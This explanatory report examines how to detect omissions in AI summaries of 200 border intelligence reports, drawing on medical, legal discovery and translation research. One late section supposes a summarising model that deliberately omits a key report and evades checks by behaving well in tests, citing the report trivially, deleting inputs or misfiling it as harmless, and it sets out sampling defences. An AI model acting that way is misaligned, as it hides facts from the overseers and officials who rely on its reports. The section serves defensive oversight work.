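A check can also meet its average target while failing badly on a small group of cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a paper on AI systems that operate software tools, shows that the loss within a group can be as high as the overall target divided by the group's share of cases. If surprise crises made up 5% of an agency's summaries, a checker could miss every omission in them and add only five percentage points to an average with a 15% limit. The agency could calibrate separately for surprise crises, but it would need at least 19 of them, and they would have to resemble one another.

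### Experts disagree about what matters

Both systems treat somebody's judgement as the right answer, and the experts in these studies often disagreed. One clinician confirmed 117 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates and the other confirmed 95, but both confirmed only 71. Cohen's kappa was 0.43 for OmitEHR's candidates and 0.18 for the other pipeline's. That gap exaggerates the difference in agreement, because kappa tends to fall when nearly all answers are "no". The clinicians gave the same verdict on 72% of OmitEHR's candidates and 74% of the other pipeline's.

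The two clinicians agreed better on the narrower question of whether a doctor's summary covered a given sentence, with a kappa of 0.65. GPT-5-mini's labels agreed less well with either clinician, with kappas of 0.45 and 0.41. OmitEHR was trained on those labels, so it learned from a somewhat noisy record of what doctors had included. But the clinicians' own answers were noisy too. In 58 cases both disagreed with the model, and a third annotator sided with the model in 26 of them.

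This kind of disagreement can determine whether a guarantee holds. Bedi and colleagues calibrated CARE on labels from GPT-5 and then rescored it on 15 consultations that two clinicians had labelled. With the same thresholds, CARE missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels, which met the 15% target, but 21.0% by the other's. Fifteen documents are too few to rely much on the exact figures.

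An agency would therefore have to decide whose judgement counts before calibrating anything. For warnings of war, it would be safer to treat an item as important if any one expert thinks it is, though this would produce more flags. For a routine daily summary, it might be sensible to require two experts to agree.

### Training on an intelligence archive

US agencies already have part of the labelling done, because their sourcing rules require endnotes that list the reports used in an analytic product. A model would still have to identify which statements in each report the analyst used.

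An agency's archive may not show which reports an analyst saw and left out. OmitEHR could treat everything in a patient's notes as available to the doctor, but an agency would need logs of what each analyst had received. Without them, it would teach the model that a report was unimportant when the analyst had never seen it. Analysts also leave out important reports for reasons such as protecting a source. The agency should train on summaries that people wrote, as Lin and colleagues did, because machine-written ones would pass on the earlier model's omissions.

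A model can learn routine decisions from government archives. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), Souza, Coelho and colleagues trained software on US State Department cables from the 1970s. The software identified 90% of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11% of the others, according to Columbia Entrepreneurship's *Applying AI to Identify State Secrets* (2016). Secret cables were more likely than others to have been lost or corrupted, so an archive may be least complete where the material is most sensitive. According to the American Historical Association, the department began using machine learning alongside human reviewers in March 2023 to decide which of its cables from 1998 to declassify.

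### Warnings without a precedent

Officials routinely judged whether cables were secret, and did so many thousands of times. An unprecedented warning has few or no past examples to learn from, so a model trained on analysts' choices may well rank it low. This is an inference from the training method, since neither OmitEHR nor CARE has been tested on intelligence reporting.

The closest evidence comes from *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), which studied 1.95 million State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. Historians later selected 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official record of US foreign policy. The researchers trained a model on the historians' selections from 1973 to 1978, then used it to pick out the important cables from 1979. Of the 200 cables it picked, 27 were among those the historians had selected. It missed the other 141 that they had selected.

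One of the missed cables was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. No other cable in the official volumes for those years was like it, and its author had filed it as unclassified administrative business. The model gave it the second-lowest score of all the cables the historians had chosen.

The comparison with intelligence is imperfect because historians chose with decades of hindsight, whereas an analyst chooses for a reader who has to act now. The model was also a decision-tree system that worked from topics and filing labels, and a current language model would interpret the text far better. Important cables were much rarer than key items in the border reports. Risi and colleagues suggest that a version tuned to miss less could find more than 80% of the historians' choices, but with many more false alarms.

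Their data also support using more than one ranking. A simple score based on how urgent and secret officials had marked each cable found only 17 of the 168 important ones, but the trained model had missed 14 of those 17. Together the two methods found 41. An agency could combine a ranking learned from its archive with a model's direct judgement of importance, then check whether the summary covers everything near the top of either list.

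It could also send an analyst the reports that least resemble anything in the archive, whatever their salience score. That might have kept the cable about hiring from being missed. It would probably not help with the ammunition report, because units also draw ammunition for ordinary exercises, and an archive would contain many similar reports that analysts had rightly left out.

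## Meeting records: changing a source fact to see whether the summary depends on it

After an analyst or a trained ranking has picked out an important fact, someone must still decide whether the summary covers it. This may be hard to tell from reading the summary if the wording is vague, as when reserve units "have raised their readiness". *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) replaces the fact in the source with a plausible alternative, leaves the summary unchanged, and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should drop if the summary conveys the fact and otherwise stay about the same.

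### How the score works

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, based on the text so far. It can also score a text that someone else wrote. The software feeds in that text one token at a time and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The score is the average of the logarithms:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

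X is the source, S is the summary, T is the number of tokens in the summary, and sₜ is the token at position t. The term p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) is the probability of that token given the source and the summary tokens before it. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable summary. Dividing by T keeps length alone from lowering a summary's score.

The test then compares two scores for the same summary:

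Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

X′ is the source with the fact replaced. A large positive Δ suggests that the summary includes the fact, and a Δ near zero suggests that it leaves the fact out.

Suppose a tester changes "live ammunition" to "blank ammunition" in report 168 and scores two 20-token summaries. The numbers are invented.

| Summary | Score, original source | Score, altered source | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
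| "Reserve units have drawn live ammunition …" | −1.20 | −1.35 | 0.15 |
| "Reserve units have drawn supplies …" | −1.30 | −1.31 | 0.01 |

A Δ of 0.15 per token adds up to 3.0 over 20 tokens, which makes the first summary about 20 times less probable (e³ ≈ 20). The second becomes only about 1.2 times less probable.

The replacement has to change the meaning while staying grammatical, plausible and of the same type, as "blank" does here. The result can depend on which replacement the tester picks, so Karkehabadi and colleagues average Δ over up to three.

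The idea comes partly from machine translation, where Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, used the same average to look for untranslated words. They deleted phrases from the source one at a time and flagged a phrase as a possible omission if the translation became more probable without it. On Chinese–English translations, the method caught 62% of the segments in which human raters had marked an omission, but only about 26% of its flags were right. On English–German, it caught 19%, and 22% of its flags were right.

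Nobody had to name a phrase in advance, because a translation, unlike a summary, should carry everything.

### The test on meeting transcripts

The test material came from *QMSum* (2021), a collection of 232 meetings with 1,808 questions and summaries that answer them. Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of summaries from it. Each pair contained an original summary and a copy in which a rule-based edit had removed or blurred one fact. The edits affected 24 reasons for decisions, 24 qualifications, 20 quantities, and 12 facts about times, causes or comparisons.

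Four open models scored the summaries: Falcon-7B, Llama-3-8B, and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen summary with an omission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen complete one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across the four models, AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825 with up to three replacements per fact, and from 0.713 to 0.779 with one.

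The best method that only compared texts scored 0.640, using DeBERTa, a small language model, to judge whether the summary implied the fact. This is a weak baseline. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared ways of listing what an answer covers and misses. In a manual check of 50 samples, 88% of the lists were fully correct when a large model produced them directly, compared with 48% for a pipeline that tested whether one statement implied another. Karkehabadi and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-14B whether each summary covered the named fact and averaged its answer with an implication score, which gave 0.622. They did not ask a current frontier model, which would be the obvious comparison.

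On Falcon-7B, changing the source fact affected the complete summary's score more than the altered version's in 72 of the 80 pairs. To check a single summary, an editor would need a cut-off for Δ, but the AUROC does not give that cut-off or the number of false alarms it would produce.

Many of the "omissions" were vaguer wording rather than missing sentences. In one pair, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" became "a large share", and in another "titanium" became "lighter alloy". This makes the test relevant to phrases like "raised their readiness", but less relevant to summaries that never mention the subject. Some pairs barely differed, such as "the internet" and "online access". The method was also inconsistent on blurred durations, detecting the change from "six years" to "several years" but missing the change from "two years" to "several years".

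Quantities were the easiest facts to trace. With a single replacement, the AUROC was 0.888 for quantities, 0.766 for qualifications and 0.719 for reasons. These groups are small, but the weaker result for qualifications is a drawback for intelligence work, where the missing item may well be a caveat about an untested agent.

An automated audit also found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs. In some, the replacement changed part of a longer word, and in others it left a second mention of the fact unchanged. Without those pairs, the AUROC was between 0.749 and 0.821, so the defects don't explain the result. The audit marked another 16 cases for human review.

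### Whether the named fact causes the change

Any edit to a source might change a model's probabilities, so Karkehabadi and colleagues ran several controls. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Change to the source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replace the named fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Use a replacement meant for a different example | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete the named fact | 0.731–0.787 |
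| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the fact, then subtract the effect of harmless rewording | 0.591–0.624 |

Shuffling the replacements or deleting unrelated passages reduced the method's performance to near chance, so the signal depends on changing the right part of the source. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, which is useful because software can delete a sentence more easily than invent a plausible alternative.

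The last row is the most damaging to the method. For 76 of the pairs, the researchers also reworded the fact without intending to change its meaning, measured how much this moved the summary's probability, and subtracted that from the effect of the real change. The subtraction removed most of the method's advantage over guessing, but it would have changed nothing if the method responded only to meaning. Counting how many of the fact's words appear in the summary gave 0.609, which is about as good.

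So a large Δ partly reflects shared wording. If the border summary said that reservists "have been issued combat rounds", it would cover the ammunition report in different words. Replacing "live" with "blank" in the report might then change the summary's probability less than if the summary had copied the phrase, and the check could wrongly report an omission.

The way models copy text is a likely explanation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models have one mechanism for copying exact tokens and another for copying whole words and their meaning. Rewording the source would disrupt the first mechanism even if the meaning stayed the same. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) also argues that there is no strong reason to expect equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that rewording the answer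 options in multiple-choice tests could change which one a model preferred.

The adjustment may subtract somewhat too much. A summary that carries a fact in the source's own words will be sensitive to rewording because it carries the fact, so the subtraction removes some evidence along with the noise. Some of the software-generated rewordings may also have changed the meaning slightly. Even so, Δ is not the probability that a summary covers a fact.

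### Applying it to the border reports

Somebody has to choose a fact to change, such as the ammunition, before the test can begin. Choosing it is the harder problem, which hospital systems such as OmitEHR try to solve. Once the fact is chosen, an editor can search the summary for it or ask a model whether it is there. The two methods that worked best on medical notes for Fox and colleagues check facts this way, and they also had to find the facts. For now, changing the source looks more useful as a second check on vague wording than as a replacement for checking the summary directly.

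The tester would also need to find every copy of the fact. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) hid facts in long documents and asked four models questions about them. When the input contained a second copy, 41% to 56% of the models' correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid only the marked passage, but not when they hid every known copy. In the border case, reports 12 and 57 both say that a brigade has left its barracks. If a tester altered only report 12, the summary might stay almost as probable, and the test would suggest that the summary had left the brigade out. Finding copies automatically is still unreliable. Yuan and colleagues' software found only 55% of the pages that had one.

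Headings can also contain copies of the fact being changed. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced values in source passages and asked models the same question again, to see whether the answers came from the passages or from what the models had learned in training. At first they forgot to change the passages' titles. Changing those too roughly halved the share of answers that seemed to come from memory. An agency would have to change the subject line of report 168 as well as its text.

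Even after the correction, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers still gave the original value. A scoring model with a fact in its training data may likewise assign it a high probability after the source has changed. This should matter less for a secret report than for a widely covered event. The experiment by Abbas and colleagues does not need token probabilities, but the model has to write a new answer each time. For summaries, that would test the summariser, much like planting items before it writes, and would not show what is missing from the summary an editor already has.

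Length is another obstacle. Karkehabadi and colleagues gave the scoring models only 3,500 characters of each transcript, or roughly 600 words, and checked that the relevant wording was in that excerpt. Transcripts in a related collection average about 9,070 words, according to *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024). The test therefore doesn't show whether the signal would persist if a model read all 200 reports at once.

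A long summary would also weaken the signal, because Δ is an average over every token. The total fall of 3.0 in the invented example would give a Δ of only 0.005 in a 600-token border summary, less than the 0.01 for the short summary that omitted the ammunition. Abbas and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when they compared ways of telling memory from source material. A signal measured at the disputed value had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a similar signal averaged over the sentence. Scoring the border summary one sentence at a time and looking for the largest change might help, though the meeting test did not include this method.

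The amount of computing depends on how many facts the agency wants to test. Checking 20 key items with three replacements each would take 61 scorings of the summary, including one with the original source. An agency could also delete whole reports instead of naming facts to change. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes this approach, which needs one scoring per report plus one for the original, or 201 for the border crisis. This would identify reports that the summary doesn't seem to depend on, even if the summary's citations were wrong. But reports 12 and 57 could both appear on that list, because deleting either one leaves the other in place.

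All four scoring models were small by current standards. The larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one (0.814 against 0.764), but Falcon-7B did best, so the results don't establish that a frontier model would do much better. Testing one would also be hard, because the method needs the probability of each token in a text that the tester supplies. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the guide to using Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty. OpenAI offers them for the tokens a model writes, which doesn't help with a finished summary.

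Open models avoid this problem. vLLM, a program for running them on one's own computers, can return probabilities for supplied text, as *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* explains. The model that scores the summary doesn't have to be the one that wrote it, so an agency could use a closed model to summarise the border reports and an open one to test the result.

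## Legal discovery and government trials: sampling what was left out

Changing a source fact is useful only once somebody has named the fact. An editor who doesn't know what the border summary is missing can instead read a random sample of the 160 uncited reports. US lawyers have tested their document searches this way for years. Before a trial, each side must search its own files and hand over what the other side has asked for, in a process called discovery. The files can run to millions of documents, so software predicts which ones are relevant and nobody reads most of the rest. To show that they can reasonably stop searching, the lawyers read a random sample of the documents they have set aside.

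### The elusion test

Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant after all. A lawyer draws the sample, counts the relevant documents in it and scales up the result:

elusion ≈ relevant documents in the sample ÷ documents in the sample

missed documents ≈ elusion × size of the discard pile

recall ≈ relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + missed documents)

Recall is the same idea as coverage, counted in documents instead of facts.

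Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, while recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found, so 3% elusion does not mean 97% recall. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law review article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a review that accepts 100,000 documents, of which 55% are relevant, and discards 900,000, of which 5% are relevant. The review has found 55,000 relevant documents and missed 45,000, so its elusion is 5% but its recall is only 55%.

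In the border case, three of the 160 uncited reports contain a missing key item, so elusion is 1.9% and coverage is 85%. If the summary had included only 10 of the 20 key items and the other 10 were in uncited reports, elusion would still be 6.3%.

Lawyers usually choose the sample size with a standard formula:

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected share (0.5 is the most cautious choice) and e is the margin of error. A margin of five percentage points requires 385 documents, and two points requires about 2,400. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on the number 2,399, which comes from this calculation.

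These margins apply to elusion, but the margin for recall can be much wider. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that quoting a sample's margin of error makes estimates of recall look more precise than they are. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that estimating recall to within five points requires a sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 2% of a collection is relevant, that means reading about 19,250 documents.

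The choice of test and margin can therefore add a lot of document review. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 case described by the law firm Sidley, the parties disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion. The plaintiffs also wanted 98% confidence with a two-point margin, while the defendants wanted 95% with a five-point margin. By the formula above, the plaintiffs' version requires sampling about 3,400 documents and the defendants' 385.

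### Mistakes outside the discard pile

A more serious criticism is that the elusion test samples only unread documents. In a common type of review, people read the documents that the software ranks highest, and the software learns from their decisions. If a reader wrongly rejects a relevant document, it never reaches the other side, and an elusion sample can't find it because it has already been read.

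Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, ordered a protocol that also checks the documents a review left out. After a software-assisted review, each party takes random samples of 500 documents that the review accepted, 500 that a human reader rejected and 2,000 that nobody read. The party mixes the samples, and an expert on the case reads all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from. The party then scales up the number of relevant documents in each sample to estimate the total in that group.

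An article for a professional association, ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, uses invented figures to show how much this can change the result:

| | Accepted by readers | Rejected by readers | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant in group | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

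An elusion test uses only the last column and takes the readers' decisions as correct. It gives a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but measurements on real documents support the article's argument. The article cites a 2024 comparison on 169,000 documents in which the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. In the worst, it estimated recall at 91%, compared with 55% from the fuller sample.

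The law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in June 2026, when it compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioid sales. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, a team of 24 people using ranking software appeared to have found 100% of the relevant documents when they sampled the documents they had discarded. An expert who read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection estimated that the team had found 64%. A generative AI tool found 88%.

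The expert had marked 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents as relevant, so the team had missed about 26 relevant documents, fewer than three in every hundred sampled. With so few relevant documents, the 64% has a margin of about 11 points either way. It also describes only one team's work on difficult documents, which Keeling, one of the study's authors, says in *Results Are In* the researchers chose deliberately.

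Some judges have accepted the criticism. In a 2025 dispute over insulin prices, Express Scripts wanted to validate its review with an elusion set that left out documents its own staff had checked for quality. The judge ordered it to follow the chicken protocol and sample the full collection (eDiscovery Today, *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court*, 2025). The *Joint Status Report* (2026), a July court filing in another case, lists validation methods among the issues still in dispute.

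### How much a miss matters

Defenders of a less demanding check reply that the law requires a reasonable search, proportionate to the case, and that no search finds everything. Ahmadia and colleagues accept elusion as one way to estimate recall if lawyers combine it with the size of the discard pile and the share of relevant documents in the collection. Several of them work for Relativity, whose elusion method the ACEDS article criticises. Yet they too recommend a random sample of the full collection as the final check on most reviews, so the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests.

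Roitblat (2021) asks in *FOMO* whether the missing documents are worth the cost of finding them. They may not be if they repeat what the lawyers already have. If a review has an independent 20% chance of missing each relevant document, a fact that appears in three of them has only a 0.8% chance of being missed entirely. The chicken order partly allows for this by treating a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but it also calls for considering whether the missed documents are new and important or merely duplicates.

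This answer works well for most lawsuits but poorly for the border crisis, where each key item appears in only one report. The summary's 85% would be above the range in the chicken order, even though the minister would not know about the ammunition. An agency should adopt the order's questions about novelty and importance, and treat the percentage as secondary.

### A sample of 30 border reports

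Cameron notes that the Redgrave study tested only yes-or-no labels, not summaries. An editor can check the border summary with a similar yes-or-no question by asking whether each sampled report contains a key item that the summary lacks.

Suppose the editor has time for 30 of the 160 uncited reports, and three of the 160 matter. The chance of drawing at least one of the three is:

1 − (130 × 129 × 128) ÷ (160 × 159 × 158) = 47%

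The fraction is the chance that all three are among the 130 reports left unread. The chance that the sample includes the ammunition report in particular is 30 ÷ 160, or 19%.

The editor would have to draw 101 reports for a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. The ammunition report would still have a 37% chance of going unread, and lowering that to 5% would take 152 reports. At two minutes each, 30 reports take an hour, 101 take almost three and a half hours, and the whole pile takes a little over five. For a summary that could influence a decision about war, the editor might as well read everything.

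If the sample of 30 turns up one key item, the estimates are:

elusion ≈ 1 ÷ 30 = 3.3%

missed key items ≈ 160 × 1 ÷ 30 = 5.3

recall ≈ 17 ÷ (17 + 5.3) = 76%

True recall is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 25 missed items, which puts recall between 40% and 94%. That range is too wide to tell a good summary from a bad one.

More often than not, the sample would contain none of the three missing key items, and the estimated recall would be 100%. The editor could then say with 95% confidence only that no more than 13 were missing, so recall could still be as low as 57%.

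In practice, a missing fact found in the sample is more useful to an editor than the estimate, because the editor can add it and has a strong reason to read the remaining 130 reports.

Sampling works better for testing the summariser across many summaries. Suppose an agency checks 30 uncited reports for each of 50 summaries, and all 50 resemble the border summary. It would read 1,500 reports and find about 28 missing items. The estimated recall would be about 85%, with an interval of roughly 80% to 90%. The reading would take 50 hours, which is reasonable for a system that the agency plans to use every day.

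A summary can cite a report and still omit its most important fact, much as a person reviewing documents for a lawsuit can wrongly reject one. Besides sampling the 160 uncited reports, the agency should sample the cited ones and check whether their key items reached the summary.

Neither sample covers material that a filter removed earlier. The Broiler Chicken protocol assumes that the collection is complete, so a separate check has to establish that.

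### Reading the riskiest reports more often

An editor can sample reports on reserve units at a higher rate than reports on grain prices. Suppose the editor sorts the 160 uncited reports into 40 that look risky to ignore, because they concern troops, supplies or new agents, and 120 that look harmless. The editor then reads 20 of the risky reports and 10 of the harmless ones, still 30 in total.

The ammunition report, if it is in the risky group, now has a 50% chance of selection instead of 19%. How much the editor gains overall depends on how good the sorting was:

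| Missing key items in the risky group | Chance of finding at least one, simple sample | Chance of finding at least one, weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 47% | 88% |
| Only the ammunition | 47% | 58% |
| None | 47% | 23% |

The estimate has to correct for the uneven selection. Each item found in the risky group stands for two, because the editor read half of that group. Each item found in the harmless group stands for 12. The total is:

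missed key items ≈ (40 ÷ 20) × risky items found + (120 ÷ 10) × harmless items found

If the ammunition report is the only find, the estimate is two missed items and a recall of 17 ÷ 19, or 89%. If the only find comes from the harmless group, the estimate is 12 missed items and a recall of 59%. An editor who forgot the weights would get 76% in both cases.

The weighted estimate is correct on average but can be less stable. When only the ammunition is in the risky group, the standard deviation of the estimated number of missed items is 4.8, compared with 3.6 for a simple random sample. When all three are in the risky group, it falls to 1.7. An agency that wants to catch dangerous omissions should weight its samples, but one that mainly wants a reliable score for a contractor's product might prefer a simple random sample.

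A salience ranking like OmitEHR's could sort the reports. The editor must still read some from the harmless group, because the agency can't learn what a group contains if its reports have no chance of being selected.

### An audit of three medical scribes

The largest of these audits of machine-written text tested the scribes rather than sampling discarded documents. In *One note in three*, researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes. The sources were recorded British consultations with actors as patients, American clinic visits and scenarios the researchers wrote. Overall, 31.3% of the notes had a verified failure. The rate ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% by product, but this isn't a fair ranking because the products received the consultations in different ways.

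The researchers verified the failures in two stages. A model went through every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error in each of the first eleven passes and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then read the full note and transcript for each of these, with instructions to reject the finding if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements, which left 618 findings.

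In sample checks, a physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 surviving findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers had mixed in 13 findings that the models had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors too. These samples can't show whether the models were stricter than doctors would be or whether doctors asked to check a list of alleged errors tend to agree with it.

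To see how much the strictness mattered, the researchers had 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, judged in four ways:

| Who judged | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
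| Stricter model, told to uphold anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes therefore have a failure rate of 28% or 97%, depending mostly on one instruction. An elusion test on intelligence reports would have the same weakness. Two readers will report very different recall for the same summary if one counts only facts that could change a decision and the other counts anything worth knowing, so the agency has to write down what counts as a key item before anyone starts reading.

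This audit found unusually few omissions. They made up 23.1% of the findings and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. One cause was the verification step, where the models upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the errors proposed in the search for omissions. Omissions are harder to uphold because a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact wasn't needed.

The researchers had a model reread 40 of the rejected omissions, in effect an elusion test on their own discards. The model attributed most of the rejections to defensible judgements about importance or scope. In ten cases, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The model considered three rejections (7.5%) wrong.

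The models rejected about 1,200 proposed omissions and upheld only 78, so even a 7.5% error rate among the rejections would mean that roughly 90 real omissions were lost and recall for omissions was below 50%. This is a rough estimate because the 40 rejections checked were not a simple random sample. The physician also sided with the original rejection in all three disputed cases, which would bring the estimate of lost omissions down to zero. Three disputed cases out of 40 are too few to settle how many were lost.

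The 31.3% figure has other limits. It drops to 24.8% after excluding invented names, sexes and dates, some of which a patient's record would have prevented. It also leaves out any error that none of the twelve passes proposed. A person reading random parts of the transcripts might have found some of these errors, since a random sample doesn't depend on a model to suggest where to look.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

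In 2024 the UK Home Office tested a language model that summarizes asylum interview transcripts, some of them 50 pages or longer. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists reviewed every summary, rather than a sample, before caseworkers could use it. They withdrew 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went through the ordinary process.

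The published evaluation combines the two faults in one figure, so the share with omissions is unknown. It also doesn't describe how closely the specialists compared each summary with its transcript, or how many faults they missed. The 9% is therefore the share of summaries that failed this review, and the true share with an omission could be higher or lower. The Home Office may have set a strict standard for withdrawing a summary, as the scribe researchers did for counting a failure as verified.

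Caseworkers had some doubts about the summaries that passed. Only 26 people responded to the survey, and 23% of them (about six people) were not fully confident in the information. Only 42% thought the summaries gave the right amount of information. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said this reduced the time they saved. Reviewing a transcript still took 23 minutes less on average with the tool.

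The Home Office also sampled the asylum decisions, and about the same proportion passed its quality check with the tool as without it. This is reassuring about the pilot but provides little evidence about omissions, because the caseworkers still had the transcript and were not allowed to decide a case from the summary alone. They could make up for a gap in the summary, which a minister with only the border summary could not do.

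Reviewing everything is practical when each summary covers one transcript. It would be much harder with 200 reports per summary, and harder still to sustain after the pilot, when checking would reduce the time saved. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department had not yet put the summarisation tool into operational use.

### When a model leaves something out on purpose

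A model that deliberately left out the ammunition report could try to avoid detection by behaving well in tests or giving a harmless-sounding reason for the omission. Neither tactic helps against a random sample that an editor draws after the summary is finished, because the model can't predict which 30 reports the editor will read and can no longer change the text. The ammunition report has a 19% chance of selection whether the model omitted it accidentally or deliberately.

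An editor who reads 30 of 160 uncited reports has a 19% chance of selecting the one a model hid. If the model hid one report from every summary and the editor repeated this check each time, the chance of selecting at least one hidden report would pass 95% after 15 summaries.

Sampling works only if the agency has kept every report that the model received. The agency should save a copy of the reports before the model starts, in a place the model can't alter, and draw the sample with random numbers that the model can't influence. If the model can delete a report or decides which reports count as its input, the sample will come from an incomplete set.

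The model could also cite the ammunition report for something trivial, such as the delivery of supplies, which would remove it from the uncited reports being sampled. Sampling from all 200 reports would keep it eligible, but a sample of 30 would give each report a 15% chance of selection. If the sampling is weighted by risk, someone other than the summarising model should sort the reports, because the model could hide a report by putting it in the harmless group.

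Readers also have to recognise what matters. The expert in the Redgrave study missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, judging by the ones he later changed his mind about. If a reader of the border reports had an 80% chance of seeing why the ammunition mattered, the chance of catching it with a sample of 30 from the uncited pile would fall from 19% to 15%. To improve their chances, readers need to know about the troop movements before they start.

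They should also decide which facts are important before they see the model's explanation, which could be persuasive without being right, especially if the model is hiding something. Redgrave's expert changed his assessment of 16 out of 151 documents after reading the AI's reasoning, and Cameron points out that nobody checked whether the AI was right or merely persuasive.

Finding a report that the summary omitted would not prove that the model left it out on purpose, because an accidental omission looks the same. Investigators would have better evidence of intent if the items missing from many summaries all supported the same conclusion, for example that a neighbouring state was preparing to attack.

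## Comparing summaries written by independent models

An editor who reads a random sample of 30 uncited reports will probably miss the one about live ammunition. It takes much less work to have a second model summarise the same 200 reports and check what appears in only one of the summaries. This comparison can't reveal facts that both models left out, and studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often leave out the same facts.

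### How the comparison works

1. Each model receives all 200 reports and writes its summary without seeing the other's.
2. Software splits both summaries into single claims and pairs up the claims that mean the same thing.
3. The software lists the unpaired claims, each with the report it cites. This list is sometimes called a contrastive summary.
4. An editor opens the cited reports and decides whether each claim is true and whether the reader needs it.

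The main advantage of this method is that reviewers don't need to know in advance what is missing. Claims that appear only in the second summary are possible omissions from the first, and each can be traced to a specific report. The list of differences should also expose some fabrications, because two models are less likely to invent the same claim than to report the same true one.

The list of claims that appear in only one summary should be short enough to check. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 pick the most important fifth of the sentences in web documents. On a typical document, each model picked 14 sentences, 8.7 of which the other model also picked. If two border summaries of 60 claims each overlapped at that rate, about 45 claims would appear in only one. At two minutes each, an editor would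 need an hour and a half to check those claims, compared with more than five hours for the 160 uncited reports.

Vague wording can still cause the software to miss a difference between the summaries. If one summary says that reserve units "have raised their readiness" and the other says they have drawn live ammunition, the software might pair the two claims and omit the ammunition from the list. The agency should therefore set the software to leave doubtful pairs unmatched.

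### Estimating what both summaries missed

Suppose the second border summary includes 16 of the 20 key items, and 15 of those are also in the first.

| Key items | In the second summary | Not in the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first summary | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| Not in the first | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

By comparing the summaries, the editor recovers one of the three items missing from the first. Together the summaries contain 18 items, so coverage rises from 85% to 90%. Two items are still missing, and the ammunition may well be one of them.

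The editor can't see the bottom row of the table, but there is a well-known way to estimate it. Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, describes a version that the mathematician George Pólya proposed in 1975 for two proofreaders. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* errors are on both lists, then:

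total errors ≈ a × b ÷ c

Let *e* be the true number of errors, and let the two proofreaders notice shares *p* and *q* of them. Then *a* is about *pe* and *b* is about *qe*. If the proofreaders work independently, *c* is about *pqe*, so *ab*/*c* is about *e*.

For the border summaries, the estimated total is 17 × 16 ÷ 15 = 18.1 items. The editor already has 18, so there appears to be almost nothing left to find, although two key items are missing.

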